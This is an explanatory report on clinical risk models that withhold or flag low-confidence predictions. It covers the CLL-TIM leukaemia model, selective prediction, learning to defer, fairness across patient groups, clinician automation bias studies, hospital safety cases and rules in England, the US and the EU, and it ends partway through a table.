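### CLL-TIM and the selection of patients for a trial

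Researchers in Denmark have used a confidence rule to decide who could enter a drug trial. Chronic lymphocytic leukaemia (CLL) is a blood cancer that often needs no treatment at first but weakens the immune system, and many patients die of infections. *Machine learning can identify newly diagnosed patients with CLL at high risk* (Agius, Brieghel and colleagues, 2020) presents the CLL Treatment-Infection Model (CLL-TIM), which predicts whether a newly diagnosed patient will have a serious infection or start leukaemia treatment within two years. The researchers counted any blood culture a doctor ordered as an infection, whatever the result.

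CLL-TIM averages the outputs of 28 algorithms, and an average above 0.5 means high risk. The prediction counts as high-confidence only if the average is above 0.58 or below 0.28. The researchers chose these cut-offs so that 20% of a validation group would get a high-confidence prediction of high risk and 30% a high-confidence prediction of low risk.

Of the 646 test patients, 261 had a high-confidence prediction and 385 a low-confidence one, so coverage was 40% instead of the intended 50%. In the high-confidence group, patients the model classified as high-risk had events at 7.3 times the rate of those it classified as low-risk (a *hazard ratio* of 7.3). In the low-confidence group, the hazard ratio was 2.1.

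The rule does not measure agreement among the algorithms, although Agius and colleagues conclude that such agreement is a reliable measure of uncertainty. If all 28 algorithms gave 0.45, they would agree completely, but the prediction would still be low-confidence. The gap between the hazard ratios would also appear if every estimate were exactly right. Patients with true risks of 70% and 15% differ almost fivefold in risk, while patients with true risks of 55% and 40% differ by a factor of 1.4. The two hazard ratios show that extreme scores separate patients better than middle scores do, which is true of any model that ranks patients reasonably well.

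The study also reports that CLL-TIM found 75% of patients with events. That figure covers only the 145 high-confidence patients in a subgroup of 288 with complete data, so it leaves out events among the other 143. Similarly, in the invented hospital, sensitivity among scored patients rises slightly, from 53% to 56% (50 of 90), but the share of all readmissions that the model catches falls to 33% (50 of 150).

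The PreVent-ACaLL trial tests whether three months of acalabrutinib and venetoclax can help patients before they would normally need treatment. Only patients with a high-confidence, high-risk prediction can enter the randomised part, which reduces the chance of giving the drugs to people who don't need them. CHIP's *PreVent-ACaLL Initiation Flowchart* (2021) groups high-risk, low-confidence patients with the low-risk patients, whose usual care the trial only records. This default makes sense when unnecessary treatment is the main worry, but it would work badly for follow-up calls, because patients whose predictions are withheld often need a call.

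CLL-TIM classified 86 of the 288 patients as high-risk, 60 of them with high confidence. The rule excluded the other 26 predictions, of which about 15 were wrong but about 11 were correct.

ecancer's *MCED blood test trial fails primary end point*, a page of conference interviews, includes one with Carsten Niemann, who leads the research. The trial pre-screened just over 500 patients. Among high-risk, high-confidence patients, 54% remained free of infection and treatment, compared with up to 95.9% in the low-risk groups. They also did worse than high-risk, low-confidence patients. The ranking therefore held up in later years and in Sweden and the Netherlands. But the 54% describes only the high-risk patients who did not enter the randomised part, by their own choice or a doctor's, and they may differ from those who did.

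The randomised comparison has not yet produced clinical results. *Preventing Infections with Acalabrutinib Plus Venetoclax* (Liu, 2025) describes the first 15 patients, in whom the drugs lowered some markers of inflammation. The trial's register entry, *PreVent-ACaLL* (ctis.eu), lists it as ongoing, with 50 patients planned and recruitment closed in 2025. Even a clear benefit would provide little evidence about the confidence rule, because every randomised patient has a high-confidence prediction. Testing the rule would also require randomising high-risk patients with low-confidence predictions.

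A CLL-TIM prediction may be low-confidence only because data are missing. In the 2020 study, predictions based only on information from the time of diagnosis were mostly low-confidence, and adding years of infection and laboratory records raised confidence. Agius, Riis-Jensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deployment and validation of the CLL treatment infection model*, then connected the model to a Danish hospital record system, which shows doctors the confidence beside the risk. The stage of the disease was missing for 72% of patients and a key genetic result for 91%, mostly because the hospitals kept them as free text. For many of these patients, the remedy is to enter the missing result, but entering all of the model's data by hand takes almost an hour per patient.

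### When confidence ranks patients wrongly

Abstention depends on the model being wrong more often about the patients it is less confident about. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, gives the exact condition. For every pair of cut-offs a < b:

P(correct | a ≤ c(X) < b) ≤ P(correct | c(X) ≥ b)

Raising the confidence cut-off from a to b makes the remaining estimates worse on average if the patients between the two cut-offs have a lower average error than those above b. If this happens for no pair of cut-offs, selective risk never rises as the cut-off goes up. A hospital can check by sorting past patients into bands of confidence and comparing the error rates.

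Doku argues that the condition usually holds when the model is uncertain because it has little data, and can fail when circumstances have changed. The evidence for failure comes from a model that predicted people's later film ratings from their earlier ones. Its confidence was the number of past ratings it had for the person or the film, whichever was smaller. Withholding the least certain 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035, worse than no abstention. When uncertainty was measured by the disagreement among five models instead, withholding 25% lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001. A hospital could have the same problem after a change in treatment. A confidence score based on the number of similar past patients would be high, even though the hospital treated all of them in the old way.

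In the study, the model assigned each of 10,000 MIMIC-IV hospital admissions to one of 12 care pathways, and accuracy rose steadily with confidence. Accuracy was 35% for all admissions, 64% for the 23% with the highest confidence scores and 86% for the top 8%. Using the model only for that top 8% would leave staff to sort the other 92%.

Rabanser points out that recalibration does not fix a bad ranking. Suppose all estimates are below 50% and the confidence score depends only on the estimate. Recalibrating with Platt's method then changes the estimates but not their order, so the hospital withholds estimates for the same 200 patients.

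### Learning to defer

All of these rules look only at the model's errors. *Learning to defer* also uses the clinicians' errors, and sends a patient to a clinician when the clinician is more likely to be right. With free clinician time, the best rule is:

abstain if P(clinician wrong | x) < P(model wrong | x)

Suppose that, in one group of 100 patients, the model would be wrong about 30 and clinicians about 40. In another group of 100, the model would be wrong about 20 and clinicians about 10. A rule based on the model's confidence abstains on the first group, for a total of 40 + 20 = 60 errors, more than the 50 the model would make alone. A rule that takes clinicians' accuracy into account abstains on the second group, for a total of 30 + 10 = 40 errors.

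To learn such a rule, developers need past patients with a known outcome and a clinician's own judgement. Training minimises the sum over these patients of

(1 − d) × model's error + d × (clinician's error + cost of the clinician's time)

where d is 1 if the rule sends the patient to a clinician and 0 if not. Doku's review of this research credits Madras and colleagues (2018) with presenting deferral as a way to improve the joint accuracy and fairness of people and models. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) then developed a method for training the prediction model and the deferral rule together.

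A hospital's main obstacle is getting the data. It needs judgements that clinicians made without seeing the score, including for patients whom nobody would normally assess, such as those far below the threshold. The rule also assumes that clinicians will keep making the same errors, but staff change, and *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that clinicians alter their decisions when they know the model has withheld a prediction.

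### Gaps between patient groups

Abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy for some patients. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) cites research, including a 2021 study by Jones and colleagues, showing that abstention can widen accuracy gaps between groups and lower accuracy in groups that already had the worst predictions. Uncertainty tends to be greatest in groups with little data, so the model also abstains more often for patients in those groups.

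Suppose 100 of the invented hospital's 1,000 patients are on dialysis, and that many of the model's errors about them are confident ones.

| | On dialysis | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate without abstention | 40 of 100 (40%) | 200 of 900 (22%) |
| Patients withheld | 40 | 160 |
| Errors among those withheld | 10 | 90 |
| Error rate among scored patients | 30 of 60 (50%) | 110 of 740 (15%) |

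Overall selective risk still falls from 24% to 17.5%, but dialysis patients get fewer estimates, and those they get are wrong more often than before.

The evidence from hospital records is indirect. Fanconi and colleagues' chemotherapy model was less certain about Black patients. In *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, Zink and Luan (2024) studied people who had delayed care or struggled to afford it. Their records were less reliable for 78% of the conditions examined, and a model predicting type 2 diabetes was 9.4 percentage points less sensitive for them than for other patients.

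Abstention may not help patients who rarely see a doctor. They have few recorded illnesses, so the model may confidently underestimate their risk. Adding self-reported conditions raised sensitivity by 11.2 points for patients with less access to care, so asking them a few questions may do more good than withholding their scores.

Researchers have also designed rules that balance abstention across groups. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* argues that such work usually checks only broad groups, and that confidence-based rules penalise small subgroups. It proposes using evidence from the larger group that contains a small subgroup, and abstaining only if the data rule out every consistent prediction. This would give more patients a score, but it could hide real differences. For example, the 40 dialysis patients had a 35% readmission rate, while the larger group they belonged to averaged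 15%.

A hospital or company could also abuse abstention. Rabanser shows that someone can manipulate a model's uncertainty to deny service while keeping its accuracy high, and proposes audits to detect this. Reporting coverage and missed events separately for each group would at least show which patients the model most often leaves without a score.

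## How clinicians act when a score is withheld or marked uncertain

The risk-coverage curve leaves out the patients whom the model does not score. To estimate how a hospital would do with them, researchers usually run a simulation. They collect clinicians' judgements on past cases, made without any model, and use those judgements wherever the model abstains:

team accuracy = coverage × accuracy on scored patients + (1 − coverage) × accuracy of clinicians working alone on withheld patients

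The last term assumes that clinicians who know the model has abstained will decide as they would in a hospital with no model. Learning to defer usually relies on the same assumption.

In *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using AI, one of which simulated withholding the AI's diagnosis. In that study, 40 clinicians looked for a torn knee ligament on 200 MRI scans, once with an AI diagnosis and once without, two weeks apart. The researchers found a range of AI outputs in which the AI misled clinicians more often than it corrected them, and proposed hiding its diagnosis there. They estimated that this would prevent 41.7% of the misled readings by replacing each reading in the range with the same clinician's reading from the round without AI, but they did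 not show any clinician a scan on which the AI had abstained.

*Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions* simulates a similar strategy, with assumed rates at which clinicians accept the model's advice. Withholding predictions worked best when the clinicians were better than the model, and showing everything worked best when the model was better. Varying the acceptance rates barely changed the results. But these rates only cover advice that clinicians receive, so the simulation doesn't show how they act when they learn that the model has none to give.

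### Automation bias

Hiding a score makes sense only if clinicians would otherwise follow it when it is wrong. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's advice despite contrary evidence, including one's own correct judgement. In the knee study, the AI raised average accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. But when it was wrong about a scan that a clinician had read correctly without it, the clinician switched to the wrong answer about a quarter of the time. These switches made up 132 of the 290 errors that clinicians made when using the AI. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, all of whom denied that the AI had misled them.

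Jackson and colleagues report that wrong advice lowered clinicians' performance in nine of the ten studies that measured its effect. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023) found that inexperienced radiologists were the most biased when reading breast scans, but that very experienced ones were biased too.

AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2023 experiment in which a University of Michigan team showed 572 clinicians nine written cases of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a serious breathing problem. AuntMinnieEurope's article of the same title reports that predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered diagnostic accuracy by more than 11 percentage points. Adding explanations of the biased predictions barely helped, since accuracy still fell by about nine points.

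### A test with 259 clinicians

Several of the same researchers then tested whether withholding the wrong predictions would solve the problem. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, first posted in 2025 and revised in 2026) is the main test of the assumption behind the simulations. The researchers gave 259 clinicians in nine American states, nearly all in hospital medicine, written cases based on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure.

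The usual causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient may have one, several or none. The standard treatments are antibiotics for pneumonia, diuretics for heart failure and steroids for COPD. For each patient, the clinicians estimated how likely each cause was and chose treatments. The researchers compared these choices with diagnoses that at least four physicians had made from the full medical record.

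Each clinician judged nine patients, the first three without AI. For the other six, a model scored each cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more counted as a prediction that the cause was present. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score and 134 to a version with abstention, which withheld some scores and showed the message "the model defers to you" in their place. Before they could continue, clinicians in the abstention group had to confirm that this message did not mean the condition was absent.

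The researchers built the selection rule from the known diagnoses, so it was far better than any rule a hospital could have. It withheld 28 of the 135 scores, and only about 11% of those were correct, compared with half of the withheld estimates in the invented hospital. Of the 107 scores that the rule always showed, 91% were correct, so about ten were wrong.

The table covers only the 28 scores that the rule withheld. A false negative is a condition that the clinician failed to treat or diagnose, and a false positive is a treatment or diagnosis that the patient should not have had.

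| | Clinician alone | All scores shown | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment, false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatment, false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Diagnostic accuracy | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Diagnosis, false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Diagnosis, false positives | 28% | 44% | 21% |

Wrong scores made clinicians both overtreat and undertreat. When the model abstained instead, false positives returned to 41%, almost the same as for clinicians alone, but undertreatment did not fall. Clinicians left 42% of the conditions untreated, about the same as when they saw the wrong scores (41%) and well above the 31% without a model. Jabbour and colleagues point out that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in these patients.

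The simulations therefore wrongly predicted what clinicians do. Suppose the invented hospital withholds the scores of its 200 least certain patients, 60 of whom will come back. If staff working without a model would miss 31% of those 60, a simulation would predict 19 missed patients. If the message that a score was withheld raised the rate to 42%, staff would miss 25. The rates come from treating respiratory failure, not from planning follow-up calls, so they illustrate only the kind of error a simulation can make.

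Abstention had better results for diagnosis. It brought diagnostic accuracy, the preregistered primary outcome, back to 62%, against 63% for clinicians alone. But with abstention, clinicians made fewer false diagnoses and missed more real ones than when they worked alone, perhaps because the message made them more inclined to answer "no". The increase in missed diagnoses was not statistically significant, whereas the increase in missed treatments was.

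The estimates are also imprecise. Treatment accuracy with abstention was 55% (95% confidence interval 40% to 69%). This was not significantly different from the 62% for clinicians alone, and the study reports no test of the difference from the 50% with all scores shown.

Clinicians working alone were also less accurate on the conditions whose scores were withheld (62%) than on the other 107 (76%). The patients the model got wrong were harder for clinicians too, so abstention leaves clinicians without a score on the decisions they are most likely to get wrong. Correct scores raised treatment accuracy on the other 107 to 81% when clinicians saw every score and to 83% in the abstention group. Weighting the two sets by size gives an overall accuracy of about 73% for clinicians alone, 75% with every score and 77% with abstention. Abstention did best overall, but its rule used the correct answers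 to choose which scores to withhold.

### Why a withheld score might read as "no"

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the study checked that they understood it. Or the scores still on the screen may have brought those conditions to mind more easily than the withheld one, which is known as availability bias. A readmission model produces only one score, so withholding it would leave no other scores to cause this bias. Clinicians could still misread the missing score, and would be more likely to if the hospital left an empty box with no message.

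The experiment can't distinguish between the explanations, because no group had scores hidden without a message. It also had no group that saw a doubtful score with a warning beside it, which is how many low-confidence flags would work.

The researchers also compared groups of clinicians but did not test the differences for statistical significance. The table gives the treatment results for the 28 withheld scores with the clinician alone, with all scores shown, and with abstention, in that order.

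| Clinicians | Treatment accuracy | Treatment, false negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians (191) | 62%, 52%, 54% | 32%, 40%, 43% |
| Physician assistants and nurse practitioners (66) | 66%, 48%, 61% | 31%, 43%, 41% |
| Had used decision support in practice (78) | 61%, 52%, 61% | 35%, 38%, 37% |
| Had not (181) | 64%, 52%, 55% | 30%, 43%, 43% |

Wrong scores worsened decisions more among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, who have shorter training than physicians, and abstention also undid more of the harm in these groups. Undertreatment stayed about ten points above its starting level in both professions.

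Among clinicians who had used decision support before, abstention restored accuracy fully and undertreatment hardly rose. Training might therefore fix the problem, although these clinicians were also older and more often physicians, and they missed more conditions to begin with, which left less room for undertreatment to rise. The study treats them as experienced with AI, but the survey asked only whether they had used a "clinical decision support tool", which need not involve AI.

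The setting also limits the results. Clinicians filled in an online survey, typically in about 20 minutes, with no patient in front of them. They always judged the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparisons between working with and without AI, though not the comparison between the two randomised groups. The model abstained on at least one score for half of the patients they judged with its help, which may be more often than a hospital would accept. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the model abstained (1.27 on a four-point scale, against 1.17 without AI).

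### Wildlife photographs

An earlier experiment outside medicine found that telling people about a model's abstention helped. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 online participants whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. A model had abstained on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that its hidden answer was right for half. Each participant saw 20 photographs under each of four conditions.

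| What participants saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The photograph only | 58.4% |
| A message that the model had deferred | 61.9% |
| The model's prediction | about 56% |
| Both the message and the prediction | about 59% |

The last two figures follow from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report. They think the message may have made people expect a difficult photograph and concentrate harder. The prediction did harm because participants followed it more readily when it was wrong. On its own, a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, while a correct one raised it by only 5.1. People usually agreed already with the model on the photographs it got right, so there were fewer mistakes to correct.

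The row with both the message and the prediction most closely matches a low-confidence flag that leaves the score on the screen. This combination did better than an unmarked prediction but worse than hiding the prediction and explaining why. Participants followed the model more when they were unsure of their own answer, and flags would appear on uncertain cases.

Bondi and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold for other data, tasks or levels of expertise, and Jabbour and colleagues' results support this warning. The wildlife study measured only overall accuracy for most comparisons, so it could have missed a shift towards answering "no animal", and its participants were not choosing treatments. In both studies, people given a deferral message behaved differently than they would have without one, but the message improved judgement in the wildlife study and left more patients untreated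 in Jabbour and colleagues' study.

### Showing confidence beside the score

Some researchers prefer to keep the score visible and show how sure the model is. A Radiological Society of North America news item on the mammography study lists this among possible safeguards against automation bias. Few experiments have tested it on clinicians. Only two of the 45 studies that Jackson and colleagues reviewed did, and both involved reading a test rather than using a risk score computed from a patient's record.

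In a 2019 study, clinicians read electrocardiograms with an index of how certain the algorithm was. The index improved their diagnoses overall, but they did worse when it showed high certainty, possibly because they stopped checking. A hospital that flags some patients could have the same problem with its unflagged scores. In a 2024 study, physicians read chest X-rays with advice from an AI. When the AI was uncertain, an explanation of its advice helped experts but not non-experts.

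The knee study also showed clinicians the AI's confidence, though it did not compare readings with and without that information. The researchers put a confidence level and a colour beside every AI diagnosis, and told clinicians beforehand not to rely completely on the AI, especially when its confidence was low. Clinicians still switched to a wrong answer 132 times.

*Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026) reported a similar result from a very small study. Five medical experts viewed images of blood cells alongside the model's prediction and an uncertainty score. When the prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses (40%). Some of these wrong predictions had a low uncertainty score, so the experts may have been following the score rather than ignoring it.

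General warnings about AI error may help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical context and concludes that such warnings reduce the influence of biased AI on people's decisions. Unlike a flag on one patient, however, a general warning doesn't show which estimate to doubt.

*Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making* (2023) presents SepsisLab, the closest design to a flag on a hospital risk score. It shows a patient's estimated risk of sepsis now and in the near future, with an uncertainty range, and suggests which missing laboratory tests would narrow that range most. Clinicians can then order a test as a third option besides treating or not treating, as the value-of-information argument recommends. They liked SepsisLab and thought it made for better teamwork than their existing sepsis tool,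 but these opinions do not show whether they ordered better tests or treated more of the right patients.

Clinicians' confidence in their decisions can be a poor guide to whether a tool has made them more accurate. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) tested a tool that shows kidney and obstetric specialists a patient's risk over time and the factors behind it. The specialists became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnostic accuracy did not significantly improve.

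Giving a reason with each flag might help staff use it, but studies of explanations have had mixed results. In Jackson and colleagues' review, explanations improved clinicians' performance in five studies, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In three studies, they made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

### What deployed tools display

Most tools already in use don't show how uncertain their estimates are. Gray, Page and colleagues, in *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, reviewed 130 tools described in journals up to March 2024. They counted a tool as deployed if clinicians used it, researchers had validated it in practice, or its developers had made it public, so the sample includes many online calculators.

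Of the 130 tools in the review, 90 express some uncertainty, but 68 of those give only a probability, such as a 70% risk. A probability alone conveys uncertainty about the outcome but not about the estimate. The review cites only six tools that put a confidence interval around a probability or a score. One other tool uses colour to show the size of the error, with greener meaning smaller.

Even the meaning of a probability can be unclear. Gray and colleagues describe a sleep apnoea tool that reports a risk of about 31% with the label "low risk". The figure could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition, that the patient has it on 31% of nights, or that it affects 31% of the patient's sleep. Many tools also sort patients into risk levels, and of the 35 tools whose developers explained the decision rule, 17 used arbitrary cut-offs.

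Only one of the 130 tools was tested for how its uncertain outputs affected decisions. Its developers checked whether an "unsure" answer reduced the number of missed cases. Gray and colleagues add that reporting checklists, including TRIPOD+AI, do not consistently cover how a tool presents uncertainty to its users.

### Live care

Only two of the 45 studies in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings. The others were surveys or laboratory simulations, and in 12 of them the researchers wrote the AI's advice themselves. COMPOSER's deployment in San Diego involved abstention in live care, but its before-and-after design couldn't isolate the effect of abstaining.

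Clinicians may act differently on the wards than in surveys. Survey participants give each case their full attention and often follow the AI too readily. Jackson and colleagues note that in real deployments, clinicians have tended to reject recommendations that conflict with their first judgement, and that patients' outcomes have not changed. Amusa and colleagues found that staff overrode 49% to 96% of alerts in several deployments. If staff would have ignored a wrong score, hiding it prevents little harm.

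The trials in Amusa and colleagues' review had mixed results. One that introduced a digital early warning system in stages found no change in intensive care admissions, length of stay or deaths over 12 months. Another, which randomised groups of patients, reported 35.6% lower mortality, though other improvements to care at the same hospitals may have contributed. Both compared care with and without an alert, so neither can show what a low-confidence flag would add. The review does report that a lack of transparency weakened staff's trust in a model, particularly when its predictions looked indeterminate or implausible.

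## The safety case for flagging low-confidence patients

Live studies of hospital risk scores compare care with and without an alert, so a hospital that wants to add a low-confidence flag has to justify it with indirect evidence. Operators of railways and nuclear plants justify hazardous systems with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

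### Claim, argument, evidence and context

The *claim* is what the hospital wants to establish. The hospital in the example might claim that if it flags the 200 least certain predictions in every 1,000 discharges for a nurse to review, no more returning patients will go without a follow-up call than if it showed every score. The *evidence* consists of test results, audits and trials, and the *argument* is the reasoning for why they support the claim. The *context* is the conditions under which the claim holds, such as this hospital's adult wards, one version of the model and a threshold of 20%.

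A hospital can rely only so far on evidence from a different clinical setting. Shashikumar and colleagues built the sepsis model COMPOSER for emergency departments and intensive care units, and state that it is not optimised for ordinary wards. A hospital would need new evidence to use COMPOSER's "indeterminate" label on those wards.

A *hazard log* is a running list of the ways a system could harm patients, with the cause of each hazard and what the hospital does to control it. The log for the flag might begin like this:

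| Hazard | Cause | Control | Evidence that the control works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read a missing score as low risk | Empty box on the work list | A message asking for a review, and a task for a named nurse | Share of flagged patients reviewed before discharge |
| Staff stop checking patients without a flag | Unflagged scores look approved | Random checks of unflagged patients with low scores | Missed readmissions among unflagged patients, compared with wards that have no flag |
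| Dialysis patients keep wrong scores and lose right ones | Few dialysis patients in the training data | A separate test for each patient group before launch | Error rates of flagged and unflagged dialysis patients |
| Reviews take time from follow-up calls | Too many flags | A limit on flags, or more staff | Calls completed each week |

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York, covers the part of a safety case that concerns a machine learning model. Developers first describe the model's role and the hazards it could contribute to. They turn those hazards into testable requirements, such as a lower error rate for unflagged than for flagged patients in every group. They then give evidence that the data suit the requirements, that they trained the model appropriately, that it passes tests on held-back data, and that it still meets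 the requirements inside the live system. A nurse's response to a flag lies mostly outside the model, so the hospital has to argue that part of the safety case separately.

Published clinical examples concern treatment advice for sepsis. Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-driven design of machine learning for sepsis treatment*, mapped the clinical workflow, identified sudden dose changes in blood pressure drugs as a major hazard, and redesigned the model to reduce it. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, defined four hazards for a similar system and tested it on intensive care records. The system recommended fewer hazardous decisions than the doctors had made in three of the four scenarios, with no significant difference in the fourth. These tests used past records, so they don't show how doctors would respond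 to the advice.

### What the rules require in late 2026

In England, DCB0129 sets the clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software, and DCB0160 sets it for the organisations that use their products. Under DCB0129, a supplier must submit a risk management plan, a clinical safety case report and a hazard log, according to NHS England's *Clinical Safety*. The manufacturer must also appoint a clinical safety officer. A hospital must check that the supplier complies and carry out its own risk assessment, according to NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards*. For now, the law requires health bodies only to "have regard to" the current versions, which date from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although the compliance guidance describes compliance as a legal requirement.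 Changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to bind both health bodies and IT suppliers.

Neither standard has requirements for uncertainty estimates or abstention. NHS England acknowledges that the standards don't adequately cover the risks of AI. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and all of them identified AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after launch. A consultation on revising the standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS's *Clinical Risk Management*.

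No binding rule from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires a hospital risk score to show its uncertainty for each patient or to abstain. The FDA does review software that counts as a medical device. Its nonbinding draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, covers such software from design to monitoring, with appendices on usability testing and an example model card (a summary of what a model does and how well). An FDA agenda puts the final version on its B-list of lower-priority guidance. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, lets a manufacturer get approval in advance for planned changes, which could include retraining a model when its flag rate rises.

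Federal certification of record software used to fill part of the gap. Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 "source attributes", and developers have had to manage the tool's risks. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists attributes including the tool's developer, funding source, intended use, out-of-scope use and training data. The attributes describe the model as a whole, so a nurse could learn from them that nobody had tested a score on dialysis patients, but not that the estimate for a particular patient was unreliable.

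Both requirements end on 28 December 2026, the date GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives for the new rule, HTI-5. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that certification will no longer cover a developer's monitoring of model drift. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises the government's reasons: clinicians rarely opened the model cards, compliance discouraged investment, and algorithm safety is a matter for the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. Most public comments opposed the removal, and some argued that the cards' real readers were hospital governance, purchasing and safety teams. Many tools inside the record fall outside FDA device review. A hospital that wants this information, which any safety case would need, will have to ask for it in the purchase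 contract.

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems that are relevant to flagging, including human oversight, awareness of automation bias, and monitoring after sale. It doesn't explicitly require an uncertainty estimate for each patient or specify when a system should abstain. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, delayed the duties for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. For stand-alone high-risk systems, the duties now start on 2 December 2027. Products of a type already on the market by the relevant date can stay on sale without meeting the new duties unless their design changes significantly. Adding a flag might count as such a change, which could discourage suppliers from adding one. The European Commission can also limit the duties where medical device law already has similar ones, according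 to CADE's *Council of the EU adopts AI simplification regulation under Omnibus VII*.

A hospital that follows all these rules could therefore install a score with no flag or with an untested one, so the hospital and its supplier have to make the case for the flag.

### The six premises

The argument that a low-confidence flag makes care safer needs all of these to be true:

1. Flagged estimates are less reliable than the rest, at this hospital and in each patient group.
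2. Flagged patients get more attention or more information.
3. Decisions about flagged patients are at least as good as they would be with the score shown.
4. Staff do not relax about unflagged patients.
5. The hospital can afford the extra work.
6. All of this stays true as patients and practice change.

A safety case can fail even when every premise looks plausible. If each of the six premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26%. The chances are probably not independent, since a hospital that checks one premise carefully is likely to check the others.

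### Are flagged estimates less reliable?

The hospital can test this by applying the flag rule to past patients and comparing error rates between flagged and unflagged patients. In the invented hospital, the model is wrong about 50% of flagged patients and 17.5% of the others. The gap alone doesn't prove much, because a rule that picked patients with higher estimates could also produce it. A better test compares flagged and unflagged patients who have the same estimate.

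Suppose 100 flagged patients all have an estimate of 18%, and 18 of them return. The estimate is right on average. But if 50 of them are on dialysis and 15 of those return (30%), compared with 3 of the other 50 (6%), it is too low for the dialysis patients and too high for the rest. If unflagged patients with the same estimate show no such split, the flag marks patients whose estimates are less reliable.

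Studies so far give limited support for flagging low-confidence patients. In tests on intensive care records, methods that detect unfamiliar patients flagged many people whose estimates were good and missed emergency admissions whose estimates were poor. Shashikumar and colleagues report how accurate COMPOSER's scores were, which doesn't show whether the scores it withheld would have been wrong.

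A rule can also work overall and fail for one group. Of the invented hospital's 100 dialysis patients, the model was wrong about 10 of the 40 it flagged (25%) and 30 of the 60 it didn't (50%). The difference of 25 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 43, so 100 patients are enough to detect the problem. With 20 dialysis patients and the same error rates, the interval would include zero. Supporters of the flag can answer that the hospital should pool several years of records for small groups. If that still gives too few patients, supporters shouldn't claim that the flag works for that group.

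### Do flagged patients get more attention?

A flag can make care safer only if it changes what clinicians do. The hospital's record system can show whether staff opened the chart, ordered a test or spoke to the patient after a flag appeared. Patients whose confidence scores fall just below the cut-off are almost the same as those just above it, so if they get many more reviews, the flag is probably the reason. Comparing all flagged patients with all the others would be misleading, because flagged patients are often sicker and get more attention anyway.

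There is almost no evidence that flagging low-confidence patients makes care safer. Shashikumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which a message about unusual cases helped people notice and correct a model's mistakes, and they expect that simply flagging such cases would help clinicians too. But nurses in San Diego probably saw nothing when COMPOSER flagged a case and gave no score, so the flag could not have prompted them to act.

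Staff may ignore flags, as nurses mostly did with an early warning alert that fired more than 100 times in 24 hours for some patients, according to a review by Amusa and colleagues. But the way a hospital delivers an alert can matter. The review also describes a surgical intensive care unit where an alert let nurses page doctors, pharmacists and the charge nurse to the bedside for septic shock. The time to antibiotics fell from 4.2 hours to 1.6. The before-and-after study was small, and the unit changed its teamwork as well as its alert. Still, the result suggests sending a flag to a named person with a specific task, such as ordering the missing blood test, rather than showing it to everyone who opens the chart.

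### Are the decisions at least as good?

The most relevant rates come from Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, where clinicians without a model missed 31% and clinicians told that the score was withheld missed 42%. The experiment tested treatment choices for respiratory failure, so applying its rates to the invented hospital's 200 flagged patients gives an illustration, not a forecast. At those rates, clinicians would catch about 41 of the 60 flagged patients who come back if they had no model, and about 35 if they were told that the score was withheld.

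The hospital already shows the score, so the effect of adding a flag should be measured against clinicians who see the score. Those clinicians missed 41%, so they would also catch about 35. The drop from 41 to 35 is not the effect of adding a flag.

The table also uses the experiment's false positive rates, which were 40% without a model, 55% with the score shown and 41% with the score withheld. Net benefit is the number of returning patients called minus a quarter of the number of unnecessary calls, the weight implied by the 20% threshold.

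| Who decides about the 200 flagged patients | Returning patients called, of 60 | Unnecessary calls, of 140 | Net benefit |
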